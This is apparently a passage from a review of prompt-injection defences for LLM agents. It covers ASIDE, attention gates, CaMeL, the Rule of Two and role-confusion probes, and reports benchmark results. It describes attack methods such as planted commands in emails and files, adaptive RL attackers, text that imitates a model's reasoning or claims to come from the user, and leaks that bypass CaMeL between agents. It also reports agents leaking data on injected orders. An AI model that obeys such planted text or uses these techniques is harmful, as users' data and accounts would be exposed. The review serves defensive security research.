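The two versions have the same length, and their dot product is $3 \times (-1) + 1 \times 3 = 0$, so they are at right angles. If "send" is (2, 1), its dot product with "forward" is 7. After rotation, "send" becomes (−1, 2), and its dot product with the rotated "forward" is still 7. The data version of the vocabulary keeps all the relationships between words that the model learned in pretraining. A real embedding has thousands of entries, which ASIDE groups into pairs and rotates in the same way. The rotation has no parameters to learn, but the model still needs fine-tuning to adapt to it. Dana can't prevent the rotation, because the software rotates everything it has labelled as data.

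Zverev and colleagues trained six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary instruction examples. None of the examples contained attacks, so any gain should come from the architecture. For comparison, they also trained the same models with shifted vectors and with neither change. The models with neither change had special tokens around the data and a prompt explaining which part was instructions and which was data.

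One test places an unrelated instruction either in the instruction section or in the data, and gives a high score to models that carry it out only when it is in the instruction section. ASIDE raised this score by 12 to 44 percentage points. It also reduced the share of test prompts on which fixed sets of indirect injections worked. Averaged over the six models, this share fell from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent on a set built around text tasks such as questions about emails, and from 45.6 to 28.1 per cent on the attacks used to test StruQ.

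The averages hide large differences between models. On the StruQ attacks, the attack success rate fell from 33.4 to 9.6 per cent for Mistral 7B, but only from 43.3 to 41.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen3 8B appeared to improve most, from 47 to 8.1 per cent, though its starting figure varied so much over three training runs that the size of the gain is uncertain. General response quality stayed within three points of the ordinary models'. In a separate test of how often models carry out legitimate instructions, Mistral's score fell from 45 to 25 per cent, which Zverev and colleagues attribute to the test being brittle.

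The learned shift did much worse. Its average attack rates were almost the same as the ordinary models', and it lowered the separation score on Qwen3 8B from 45 to 35. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* also finds that the added vectors mainly change how readily a model refuses and do less to help it resolve a conflict correctly.

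ASIDE's own benchmarks use attacks written in advance and single exchanges without tools. Shilov and colleagues tested it on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters that can act as an agent. On the separation test, the share of planted instructions the model followed fell from 71.3 to 8.7 per cent, so the rotation still worked as designed. But on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks such as paying a bill or working through a to-do list, the model completed only 9 of 95 tasks with no attacker present, compared with 60 for the original model. In 79 of the 95 tasks it never reached a tool result, and in one it said it was fetching the user's list and then did nothing. Its attack success rate on AgentDojo was zero, but this is weak evidence of security because the model could seldom use the tools that an attack would need it to misuse.

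Three of ASIDE's developers also worked on this retest, and the team tried several training methods and ways of applying the rotation before choosing the best, so the poor result is unlikely to be due to carelessness. The training data consisted of single exchanges, so training on agent tasks might still restore the lost ability.

### A gate in the attention formula

Shilov and colleagues' own method, Heads of Security, leaves the embeddings alone and changes attention. The standard formula has no term for who wrote a token, and they add one:

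$$\tilde a_{ij} = \frac{g_{c_i c_j} \exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} g_{c_i c_m} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Each token has a channel $c$, which the software sets to trusted, untrusted or template (the role tags themselves). The gate $g_{c_i c_j}$ is a learned number between 0 and 1 that scales the attention from a token in channel $c_i$ to a token in channel $c_j$. Each layer runs several attention computations in parallel, called heads, and every head has its own gates. If a head would otherwise divide its attention equally between the user's request and a command planted in an email, gates of 0.9 for the request and 0.1 for the command change the split to 90 per cent and 10 per cent.

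A 70-billion-parameter Llama model needs only 46,080 of these numbers, and the rest of the model stays frozen. The gates learn from the same kind of preference pairs as SecAlign. The researchers argue that adjusting so few parameters gives the model less room to pick up accidental patterns in the examples. When the prompt includes worked examples, the model scores within three points of the original on the knowledge and mathematics tests where SecAlign's scores collapsed.

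The gates have to differ from head to head. When the researchers reduced attention to outside text equally everywhere in GPT-OSS-20B, they could cut attack success on AgentDojo to 1.5 per cent, but the model then completed only 50.8 per cent of its tasks under attack. Learned gates cut attack success to 1.1 per cent, with 59.6 per cent of tasks completed. Some heads learned to attend more to outside text, as expected if the assistant must still read an email that it should not obey.

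The next table gives the share of 100 test cases in which the model's first tool call was the one the attacker wanted. The first column of results is for a fixed set of attacks, and the others are for the most successful of several RL-Hammer attackers.

| Model | Fixed attacks, no defence | Trained attacker, no defence | Trained attacker, SecAlign | Trained attacker, attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
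| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 0% | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 8% | 100% | 82% | 36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16% | 99% | 82% | 1% |

With no defence, GPT-OSS-20B at medium reasoning appears perfectly safe under the fixed attacks, but a trained attacker hijacks it almost every time. A claim that a method reduces attack success to zero is therefore weak evidence that the method works until someone has tested it with an adaptive attack.

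The gates do much better than SecAlign in all three rows. For comparison, an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI hosted model, succeeded 36 per cent of the time. But the lowest figures may overstate the gates' resistance to attack. RL-Hammer learns from its successes, and the attacker trained directly on the gated 20-billion-parameter model at medium reasoning effort succeeded in only 3.2 per cent of its training attempts, so it had little to learn from. An attacker trained against SecAlign was more effective against the gates than this one. At low reasoning effort, where training attempts succeeded more often, the attacker trained directly on the gated model succeeded 36 per cent of the time.

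Shilov and colleagues also gave an attacker the model's weights. Over 50 rounds, an automated search improved a token-level attack specifically against the gated GPT-OSS-20B. The resulting attack broke half the test cases, but it needed about three times as much computation to do so as it needed for the undefended model or SecAlign. Anyone can run this attack on an open model, but an outsider can't run it directly on a hosted model whose weights are secret.

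The gates also have drawbacks. On AgentDyn, another agent benchmark, the gated Llama model completed 18.3 per cent of tasks with no attacker present, down from 33.7 per cent without the gates. In a test of email summaries, GPT-OSS-20B told the user about a planted instruction only 3 per cent of the time with the gates, compared with 11 per cent without them. Users would probably want to know that an email contained an attempt to hijack the assistant. These results come from the developers' own tests, and others have had little time to attack the method.

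### Receiving the signal and obeying it

Researchers who hold this view have shown that a language model's vulnerability is not fixed. Changing fewer than 50,000 numbers, while leaving all the original weights in place, cut the success rate of one type of adaptive attack on one model from 99 per cent to 1 per cent. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model must treat all text alike because it reads a single stream.

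Removing the weakness would take more than a reliable signal, because a model can receive one without acting on it. Zverev and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the vectors inside a Llama model to tell instruction tokens from data tokens. With the learned shift, the classifier was right every time at the input, but several layers later its accuracy had dropped to about what it was with an ordinary model. The shifted models were no harder to attack on average, even though the software had marked every token correctly.

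The rotation lasts longer and affects behaviour. An ASIDE model obeyed planted instructions almost twice as often when the researchers gave them the unrotated vectors, but it obeyed some even with the rotation in place. ASIDE's code guarantees that Dana's words arrive rotated, but what the model then does with them depends on learned weights. The same is true of the gates, which never close completely. None of these methods offers the guarantee that a parameterised query does, and Shilov and colleagues accept that no finite set of tests could provide one.

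*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that software outside the model must separate instructions from data, because neither prompting nor fine-tuning does so reliably. SecAlign's record supports the premise, but the conclusion does not follow from it, because changes to the architecture go beyond prompting and fine-tuning. Even *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), whose title suggests little hope for present designs, lists architectural separation as the likely counterpart of a processor's no-execute marking.

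All of these methods also rely on software outside the model to label text correctly, and successful training makes labeling mistakes more harmful. *When Context Gets Root* (2026), a study of the software that runs agents, points out that a model trained to respect privileged tags gives more influence to whatever appears under them. If a programming error put Dana's email under the system tag, the best-trained model would be the most likely to obey it.

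## The view that security belongs to the system around the model

SecAlign, ASIDE and attention gates are meant to stop the model from obeying a command in Dana's email. Other researchers and engineers assume that the model will eventually obey such a command, and they design the rest of the assistant so that little harm follows.

On this view, a product can be secure even if its model can still be confused, as long as its designers state which harms the product must prevent. For example, they might require that the assistant never send mail to an address the user hasn't approved. Ordinary code can enforce this rule, though no code could check that the assistant is never fooled. The code compares the address in each tool call with a list of approved addresses and refuses any other, whatever led the model to write the call.

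David C's design advice for the NCSC follows this approach. He tells designers to imagine the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools, and to limit that harm with safeguards that don't depend on a language model. He also repeats a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. Dana can't search or forward the user's mail, so under this rule the assistant can't either while it works on her email. The rule also prevents some helpful actions, such as replying with a file she has asked for.

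David C still recommends making injection harder, for instance by marking the data sections of a prompt. But he warns against blocking known phrases, which an attacker can reword endlessly, and against products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether. He also advises keeping detailed logs, because attackers usually have to refine an attack over several attempts, and failed tool calls can give early warning.

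### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an assistant is at risk of data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The email assistant meets all three conditions because it has the user's mailbox, Dana's message and a tool for sending mail. Removing any one of the three would prevent the theft, but it can be hard to find every way data can leave. Even displaying an image can leak data, because the request for the image can carry stolen text in its web address.

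Willison lists more than a dozen products in which people had demonstrated such thefts since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the data took out, so they could prevent a particular harm without fixing the model. But a vendor can't protect users who connect tools from different sources and recreate the combination themselves. One GitHub connector for agents had all three properties on its own, because it could open private code, publish changes and read public issues, which anyone can write.

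The trifecta covers only theft. If Dana's email made the assistant delete the mailbox, no data would leave. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore widens the third property. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta advises, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
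- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, or run in a test environment without private data. It could also read everything but send messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. An agent may change its configuration partway through. For example, it could research on the web, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

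Ariel Fogel, the OWASP contributor at Pillar Security, objects that attacks have already worked with only two of the properties present. Infosecurity Magazine reports the remark without naming the research behind it, but such cases are easy to construct. Willison welcomed Meta's rule in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) because it covers more than theft. In a forum thread on that article, he added that Meta's diagram wrongly marks untrusted input combined with the ability to change state as safe. For example, an assistant that reads strangers' messages and can post on a company's public account might have no private data, but a stranger could still make it post something damaging.

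Meta could reply that the public account is a sensitive system, so this assistant has all three properties and needs supervision. The rule would then hold, but designers would have to decide which systems are sensitive before applying it. Meta claims only that the rule avoids the most serious consequences of injection, and says that designs that satisfy it can still fail.

Fogel also describes attacks in which containment itself failed. In some, a list of approved commands helped the attacker because it already included the commands the attack needed. In others, the agent's output changed the boundaries of its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to confine it.

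### Two models and a controller

The trifecta and the Rule of Two specify which combinations designers should avoid. An earlier proposal, *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), keeps the whole combination in one product but divides it between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools but never receives outside text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them.

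When the user asks for a summary of Dana's email, the privileged model writes a call to fetch it. The controller fetches the email, stores it as `VAR1`, and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of `VAR1`. The controller inserts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model, stores the answer as `VAR2`, and reports that the summary is ready. The privileged model writes an instruction to display `VAR2`, and the controller shows the summary to the user. If the email contains a command, only the quarantined model receives it, and that model can only return text.

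In Willison's design, the privileged model receives an answer from the quarantined one only if the controller can verify it, for example when the answer must be one of a fixed set of categories. He called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model would undo its protection. The quarantined model could also write a summary that persuades the user to paste private data into an attacker's website. Willison proposed the pattern without testing it.

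### One request through CaMeL

Two years later, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich pointed out another gap. A quarantined model can't call a tool, but it can supply a value that the tool uses, such as a recipient's address. They introduced CaMeL, short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", to close this gap. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains how it works with an example much like the following.

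Suppose the user writes "send the minutes to the person named in this file" and attaches `contact.txt`. The privileged model receives that request and a description of the available tools, but not the contents of any file. It writes a program in a restricted version of Python, roughly like this:

```
contact = read_file("contact.txt")
address = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Find the email address of the person named in this file",
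    contact, output_schema=EmailStr)
minutes = read_file("minutes.txt")
send_email(recipient=address, subject="Minutes", body=minutes)
```

A purpose-built interpreter then runs the program and records where each value came from. It reads the contact file and marks `contact` as untrusted, because someone else may have written the file. The quarantined model receives the file's text and returns an address. The interpreter checks that the answer is formatted as an email address, and marks `address` as untrusted too because it depends on `contact`.

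If an attacker has edited the file, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, which has the right form, so the program continues. Under the dual-model pattern, the controller would then send the minutes to the attacker. CaMeL's interpreter first applies the policy for `send_email`, which might allow only recipients the user already trusts. The attacker's address isn't one of them, so the interpreter stops at the last line of the program and sends the message only if the user approves the address. The interpreter also attaches tags called capabilities to each value, which a policy can use to check who may read the minutes.

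If the file had instead contained a command to delete the mailbox, the system would not have needed a policy to stop it. The privileged model finished writing the program before anything opened the file, and no line of the program deletes mail.

The policy also interrupts honest requests. If the file names a new contact, the user must also approve that address, and someone who sees many such questions may start approving them without reading. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this fatigue and the work of writing and maintaining policies, and they say prompt injection is not fully solved. Willison nevertheless called CaMeL the first mitigation he had seen presented as offering strong guarantees. Schneier (2025) wrote in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* that it seemed like an important advance.

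### Letting numbers and fixed choices through

A privileged model that never learns anything from outside text can't do some useful jobs, such as fixing a bug that a stranger has reported. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, let some information through in a restricted form. The quarantined agent may return whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, and choices from a list the designer wrote in advance, none of which can hold a sentence. The designer also limits the length of any list of values, because a long enough list of numbers could spell out text.

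In their bug-fixing agent, the quarantined agent reads the bug report and returns the bug's category, its estimated difficulty, and the file and line numbers of suspicious code. A planner receives only these values, explores a clean copy of the code, and writes three repair plans. A judge that has read the report then picks one, but can return only its number. The privileged agent works from the chosen plan and the same restricted values.

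Jacob and colleagues compared three agents with and without this protection:

| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar scheduling | 90% | 91% | 63% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45% | 98.9% | 0% |

In the shopping test, the attack success rate is the share of products that the agent would normally have selected but rejected because of an attack. In one of the other two tests, it is the share of email threads in which the agent leaked calendar details, and in the other, the share of runs in which it created a file the attacker wanted. Each test used a single prepared injection, so the success rates of zero are weak evidence by themselves, and the stronger argument is that a number can't contain a command.

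The protection had almost no effect on performance in shopping and scheduling, where a few scores or time slots contain most of what the agent needs. The bug-fixing agent succeeded about a third less often with it, because bug reports often contain useful details that don't fit a list of categories. The protection also covers only the text that the designer treats as untrusted. The shopping agent receives two scores in place of each customer review, but it still reads the rest of the product page, so a command in a seller's description could reach it.

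### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers often compare defences on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 user tasks and, in its original version, 629 security test cases. Each case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes the benchmark's simulated settings, which cover office work, banking, travel and team chat on Slack. The benchmark puts injections where outside text would normally appear, such as an email body. A program then checks the outcome, such as whether an email was sent or money was moved, so no language model has to judge it.

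Undefended models differ widely in how often attacks succeed against them. In *AutoDojo* (2026), which used three of the four settings, fixed attacks succeeded in 58.6 per cent of cases against GPT-4o-mini and 0.3 per cent against Claude Haiku 4.5. With no attacker present, the two models completed similar shares of the tasks, 66.7 and 70.2 per cent. A defence tested on Claude Haiku 4.5 would therefore have almost no attacks left to stop.

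Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only 18 of 48 task runs (37.5 per cent) with each of the two models they tried, about half as many as with the policies off.

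CaMeL without policies closely resembles the dual-model pattern, so the same experiment gives some idea of how well that pattern works. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 pairs of banking tasks and attacks into two groups. In 97 pairs, the attacker needs a step that the plan for the user's task would never contain, such as a money transfer during a summary of recent payments. Planning before reading normally defeats these attacks. In the other 47, the plan already contains the kind of step the attacker needs. With one model and no policies, the attack succeeded in 3 of 141 runs on these harder pairs.

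The low completion rate with policies may not be unique to CaMeL. Garby and colleagues cite results from Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, whose system, TypeGuard, completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks without policies. With policies, TypeGuard completed 8 and CaMeL completed 7. Zhou and colleagues observed that many of the tasks require sending data where no secure policy would allow it.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested several defences on newly generated cases. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 17.5 per cent of cases. CaMeL reduced this to 2.5 per cent but completed only 27.5 per cent of the tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to filter the input, let through 7.5 per cent of the attacks but kept task completion at 90 per cent. A developer might reasonably prefer the filter where a successful attack would do little damage. However, it may let through more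 attacks if they are written to evade it.

Better models seem to lose less performance under CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that one agent divides among several others. CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The tests ran CaMeL without policies, so these figures leave out the extra performance penalty that Garby and colleagues measured.

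### When one agent instructs another

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a way around CaMeL in systems where agents call one another. In their demonstration, the user asks the system to message a colleague, Julie, on Slack with a summary of job applicants. One agent coordinates the work, another reads the database and a third sends messages. Each agent runs its own copy of CaMeL, and an attacker has planted a command in the database.

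The command can't change what the database agent or the coordinator does, because their privileged models never receive it. But the coordinator's program puts the summary, which contains the command, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treats the coordinator as its user, so its privileged model reads the whole request as trusted. The model then writes a program that sends the applicants' details to Julie and emails them to the attacker.

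The researchers built a multi-agent version of AgentDojo and ran 949 pairs of tasks and attacks on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of cases without protection and 0.2 per cent when each agent had CaMeL. All the remaining successes exploited the handover between agents. The researchers' extension, multi-CaMeL, sends outside values separately from the request, and its interpreter rejects any request whose wording depends on a tool's output. With multi-CaMeL, no attack succeeded. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection, but the researchers say this may reflect the attacks in the benchmark more than any immunity to stronger ones.

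Garby and colleagues found leaks inside a single copy of CaMeL. Suppose a program sets a variable to false only when a bank balance is low. If that line runs, CaMeL marks the variable as secret. If the balance is high, the line never runs and the variable stays marked as public, although its unchanged value reveals that the balance is high. The policy will then allow a later line to use the variable to decide whether to send an email. CaMeL also retries a program after a policy blocks it, and the part of the system that tracks secrets does not cover the retry loop. Each refusal can reveal one bit, so an attacker who can cause repeated attempts could recover the whole secret.

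These flaws are serious, but engineers can find them in the code and fix them. Garby and colleagues built an alternative agent on an interpreter whose information-flow rules come with computer-checked proofs. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs on the banking tasks, and the agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies. In both cases, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Debenedetti and colleagues had reported one successful attack of the same kind and placed it outside the threats that CaMeL covers.

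### What the guarantees cover

CaMeL's central guarantee concerns the order and choice of tool calls. Let $u$ be the user's request, $d$ all the outside text, and $P_u$ the program that the privileged model writes from $u$. Then

$$\text{calls}(u,d) \in \text{paths}(P_u) \quad \text{for every } d$$

The assistant makes only a sequence of calls that the program already allowed, whatever the outside text contains. If the program has no line that forwards mail, Dana can't make the assistant forward any. This guarantee depends on a correct interpreter that keeps outside text away from the privileged model. Even then, it doesn't ensure that the program suits the user's request or that the values in its calls are safe, so the policies have to restrict those values.

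| Design | What outside text can't do | What it can still do | Tasks the design rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-model pattern | Reach the model that calls tools | Supply a false value, such as an address | Tasks whose next step depends on free text |
| CaMeL with policies | Add a step to the program, or send data where a policy forbids it | Choose between steps already in the program, or supply a value the policies accept | Tasks whose steps come from outside text, or that need a forbidden transfer |
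| Type-directed separation | Pass a sentence to the privileged agent | Supply a misleading number or choice | Tasks that depend on details no permitted type can hold |

A request such as "please sort out whatever Dana needs" is difficult for all three designs because nobody can list the steps before reading her email. One of AgentDojo's banking tasks asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With policies off, CaMeL's privileged model wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. The program stayed within its plan, but the plan allowed the file to trigger a call to any tool, and two attacks succeeded.

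### Why defenders set the question about the model aside

Willison (2025) reviews *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a paper by Beurer-Kellner and thirteen co-authors from organisations including IBM, ETH Zurich, Google and Microsoft. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models. They say it is "more productive" to ask which useful agents people can build today that resist injection (quoted in Conffab's post on the paper). Their design patterns deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, they write, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

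The practical argument for this view is that a company has to decide now what its assistant may do. The company has to test each new version of a model again, but a rule in the surrounding software about recipients keeps working when the company changes models. Willison makes a similar argument, based on the fact that adaptive attackers have broken most published defences. Meta's rule applies only until models can reliably refuse injections, so its supporters need not believe that the weakness is permanent.

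The evidence for CaMeL comes from benchmarks rather than products in everyday use. Some products already offer simpler containment. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes OpenClaw, an agent that can run its tool calls in a separate container for each session. This protection is off by default and, according to OpenClaw's documentation, isn't a perfect security boundary.

Defenders of this view are right that a product can prevent a stated harm before anyone settles whether models are inherently confusable. But the quality of the model affects how much the product can safely do. A quarantined model that is harder to fool will return fewer false addresses for the user to catch. And when the user wants outside text to determine an action, someone or something has to judge whether to trust that text. Three of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks require an action based on an untrusted file, and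 the agent built by Garby and colleagues could do them only if its program explicitly declared the file's contents trustworthy.

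## Do models recognise where text comes from?

The tool tag in front of Dana's message marks it as outside data. If the assistant obeys a command in the message anyway, the model may have processed the command as if the user had written it, or it may have identified the source correctly and obeyed regardless. The first failure calls for a clearer signal of where text comes from, and the second for better training in how to act on that signal. Both failures can produce the same output, so to tell them apart, researchers examine the model's activations, the vectors it computes for each token at each layer.

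### Measuring separation from the outputs

Outputs alone can show how much difference it makes to a model where a command appears. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, turned this into the formal measure that ASIDE's developers later used. Let $g(s,d)$ be the model's distribution over responses to an instruction $s$ and some data $d$, and let $x$ be an extra command unrelated to either. The separation score is

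$$\operatorname{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)}\, D\big(g(s,\,x+d),\; g(s+x,\,d)\big)$$

where $+$ joins two strings, $D$ measures how much two distributions differ, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over many examples. A model that separates its two inputs well gives very different responses in the two cases, while one that simply ran them together would respond identically and score zero.

Nobody can compute $D$ over every possible response, so the researchers count answers instead. Each of their 9,160 test cases contains a question with a one-word answer that would hardly ever appear by chance. In one case, the model has to judge the sentiment of a passage about a failed product launch, and the extra question asks for the name of a group of crows. If the response contains the word "murder", the model has answered the question. The practical score is

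$$\widehat{\operatorname{sep}}(g) = \frac{\text{questions answered in the instruction but not in the data}}{\text{questions answered in the instruction}}$$

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions when they are in the instruction, and still answers 60 of those 80 when they are in the data. Its score is 20/80, or 25 per cent.

The researchers tested nine models available in 2024, with the instruction in the system prompt and the data in the user message. Scores ranged from 13.3 per cent for Microsoft's small Phi-3 model to 73.2 per cent for Google's Gemma-2B, and GPT-4 scored 20.8 per cent. Zverev and colleagues acknowledge that the user message is a poor stand-in for data, because developers train models to do what users ask. They then tried prompts that spelled out which part to execute and which to process. With the best of these, GPT-4's score rose to 95.3 per cent, while the average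 for the seven open models rose only from 37.5 to 52.6 per cent. GPT-4 had helped to write the test cases, which may have given it an advantage, and it still answered hundreds of questions it should have ignored. Even so, its low first score evidently reflected its default behaviour more than its ability.

High scores are also hard to interpret. Smaller models often scored better than larger ones from the same family, and the researchers suspect that the smaller models struggled to do two tasks at once. Fine-tuning raised the open models' average score to 95.5 per cent, but they then answered only 50 per cent of the questions they were supposed to answer, down from 67.8 per cent. A model can therefore ignore a command in the data for reasons unrelated to recognising its source.

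### A probe for roles

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for information about a text's source in the model's activations. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to read one property from those activations. Ordinary conversations would be poor training data for the probe because text under a user tag usually also sounds like a user, so the probe might learn to recognise the writing style instead of the tag.

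The researchers therefore took 250 passages of ordinary web text and put each one under five different role tags: system, user, reasoning (the model's scratchpad), assistant and tool. This gave 1,250 sequences in which only the tags differed. They ran the model on each sequence, recorded the activation $h_t$ at every token $t$ except the tags themselves, and trained the probe to estimate the role:

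$$P(r \mid h_t) = \frac{\exp(w_r \cdot h_t + b_r)}{\sum_{r'} \exp(w_{r'} \cdot h_t + b_{r'})}$$

The probe learns a vector $w_r$ and a number $b_r$ for each role $r$. Every passage appears under every tag, so the words don't indicate the role, and the probe has to rely on whatever the tag changed in the activations. The probe's output for the user role is the token's user score, and the tool and reasoning scores are defined the same way.

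The researchers accepted a probe only if it could identify both the tags on web text it had not seen before and the roles in real conversations, even though its training text contained no such conversations.

### Removing and replacing the tags

The probe worked as intended in a conversation with GPT-OSS-20B about growing tomatoes. The average reasoning score was 85 per cent for the model's reasoning, 3 per cent for the user's messages and 5 per cent for the model's answers.

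Ye and colleagues then deleted every tag and ran the same conversation through the model again. The reasoning text still scored 83 per cent as reasoning, even though the probe had learned only the effect of tags. When they put the entire conversation under a single user tag, the reasoning text scored 85 per cent as reasoning and only 2 per cent as user text. Something in the writing moved the activations in the same direction as a reasoning tag, and its effect outweighed that of the user tag.

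The next experiment is closer to the email assistant's situation, where a command in Dana's email would arrive under a tool tag. The researchers compared the scores of users' messages in 200 conversations under the correct tag and under a tool tag.

| Model | User score under a user tag | User score under a tool tag | Tool score under a tool tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
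| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

If the tags determined these scores, the middle column would be close to zero and the last close to 100 per cent. The pattern was similar across the models' layers, and a tool tag affected assistant-style text even less.

Position mattered most for the system role. In GPT-OSS-20B, untagged text at the very start of the input had a system score of nearly 100 per cent, while a correctly tagged system prompt placed 100 tokens later scored about 5 per cent. When a system prompt and a user message conflicted, the balance of system and user scores helped predict which instruction the model would follow, and was a better predictor than input length.

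### Text that imitates a trusted role

Ye and colleagues tested whether these scores are connected with what a model does. They wrote text that imitated a trusted role, in this case the model's own reasoning, and put it where an attacker could.

In a jailbreak test, they added such text to 313 harmful requests and sent them to six OpenAI models. Without the imitation, the attack success rate, here the share of requests that got a harmful answer, was between 0 and 4 per cent. With it, the rate was 17 to 52 per cent for the three GPT-5 models and over 80 per cent for the other three. In an indirect injection test, an agent had to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to upload a secret file. Across 100 pages, the plain command worked at most 2 per cent of the time on every model except GPT-OSS-20B, where the figure was 26 per cent. With the imitation, the command worked 56 to 70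 per cent of the time.

The imitations also gave reasons for complying, but they probably did not work by persuasion. In the jailbreak test, absurd reasons worked about as well as plausible ones (60 against 63 per cent). The researchers also had another language model rewrite each imitation, keeping its argument but removing the wording typical of the target model's reasoning. Average success fell from 61 to 10 per cent. In GPT-OSS-20B, the text's reasoning score fell from 79 to 29 per cent, and replacing a single two-word phrase lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points.

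A user's style is harder to remove because people write in so many ways. For ordinary injections, the researchers therefore kept the command the same and wrote 212 variations of the text around it. Some included a plain statement of who had written the command, others copied the message formats of other models, and 30 gave no sign of a role. The researchers made 1,000 attempts against a GPT-OSS-20B agent and measured the user score of the command itself. The agent sent the file in 2 per cent of the attempts with the lowest user scores and 70 per cent of those with the highest.

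The variations that claimed to come from the user made up 24 per cent of the total but all of the top 5 per cent by user score. An unsupported claim about who was speaking had moved the activations in the same direction as a genuine user tag. The researchers also fitted a model of the odds of success:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = -2.16 + 6.01\,U + 0.84\,c_{\text{user}} - 0.64\,c_{\text{tool}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the attack succeeds, $U$ is the user score as a fraction, and each $c$ is 1 if the surrounding text claims that role and 0 otherwise. Among variations that claim the same role, the odds of success are about 1.8 times as high when the user score is 10 points higher. The user score therefore helps predict success even when the claimed role is known.

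### How much the probes establish

Role tags leave a trace in the model's activations, though it is weak when the text's style suggests a different role. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the probe could identify the tags on neutral web text. Putting users' messages under a tool tag also lowered the user score in all four models and raised the tool score by 6 to 15 points. These results don't quite support their conclusion that to the model "sounding like a role is indistinguishable from being one".

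A probe also measures only the directions it has learned. The researchers say in a footnote that tags and style share a feature only "up to overlapping linear projections", so the tag could also affect the activations in other ways. A second probe, trained on text whose style and tag disagree, might be able to recover the tag. If it could, the model would contain correct information about the text's source but fail to use it.

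The explanation of the attacks has a similar gap. The rewriting experiment is good evidence that style affects whether a model complies, but style could do this through another mechanism, with the role score changing too but not causing the effect. The paper's experiments change the text. A more direct test would keep the text the same, shift the activations along the probe's direction, and check whether the model became more or less likely to comply.

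The evidence also comes from a small range of models. Probing requires access to activations, so the researchers could study only open models, and they chose four with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters. They measured the link between scores and success in only one, GPT-OSS-20B. Ye and colleagues reported in June 2026 that that model's roles are unusually easy for a linear probe to separate, and that the reasoning role is less often separable in other models.

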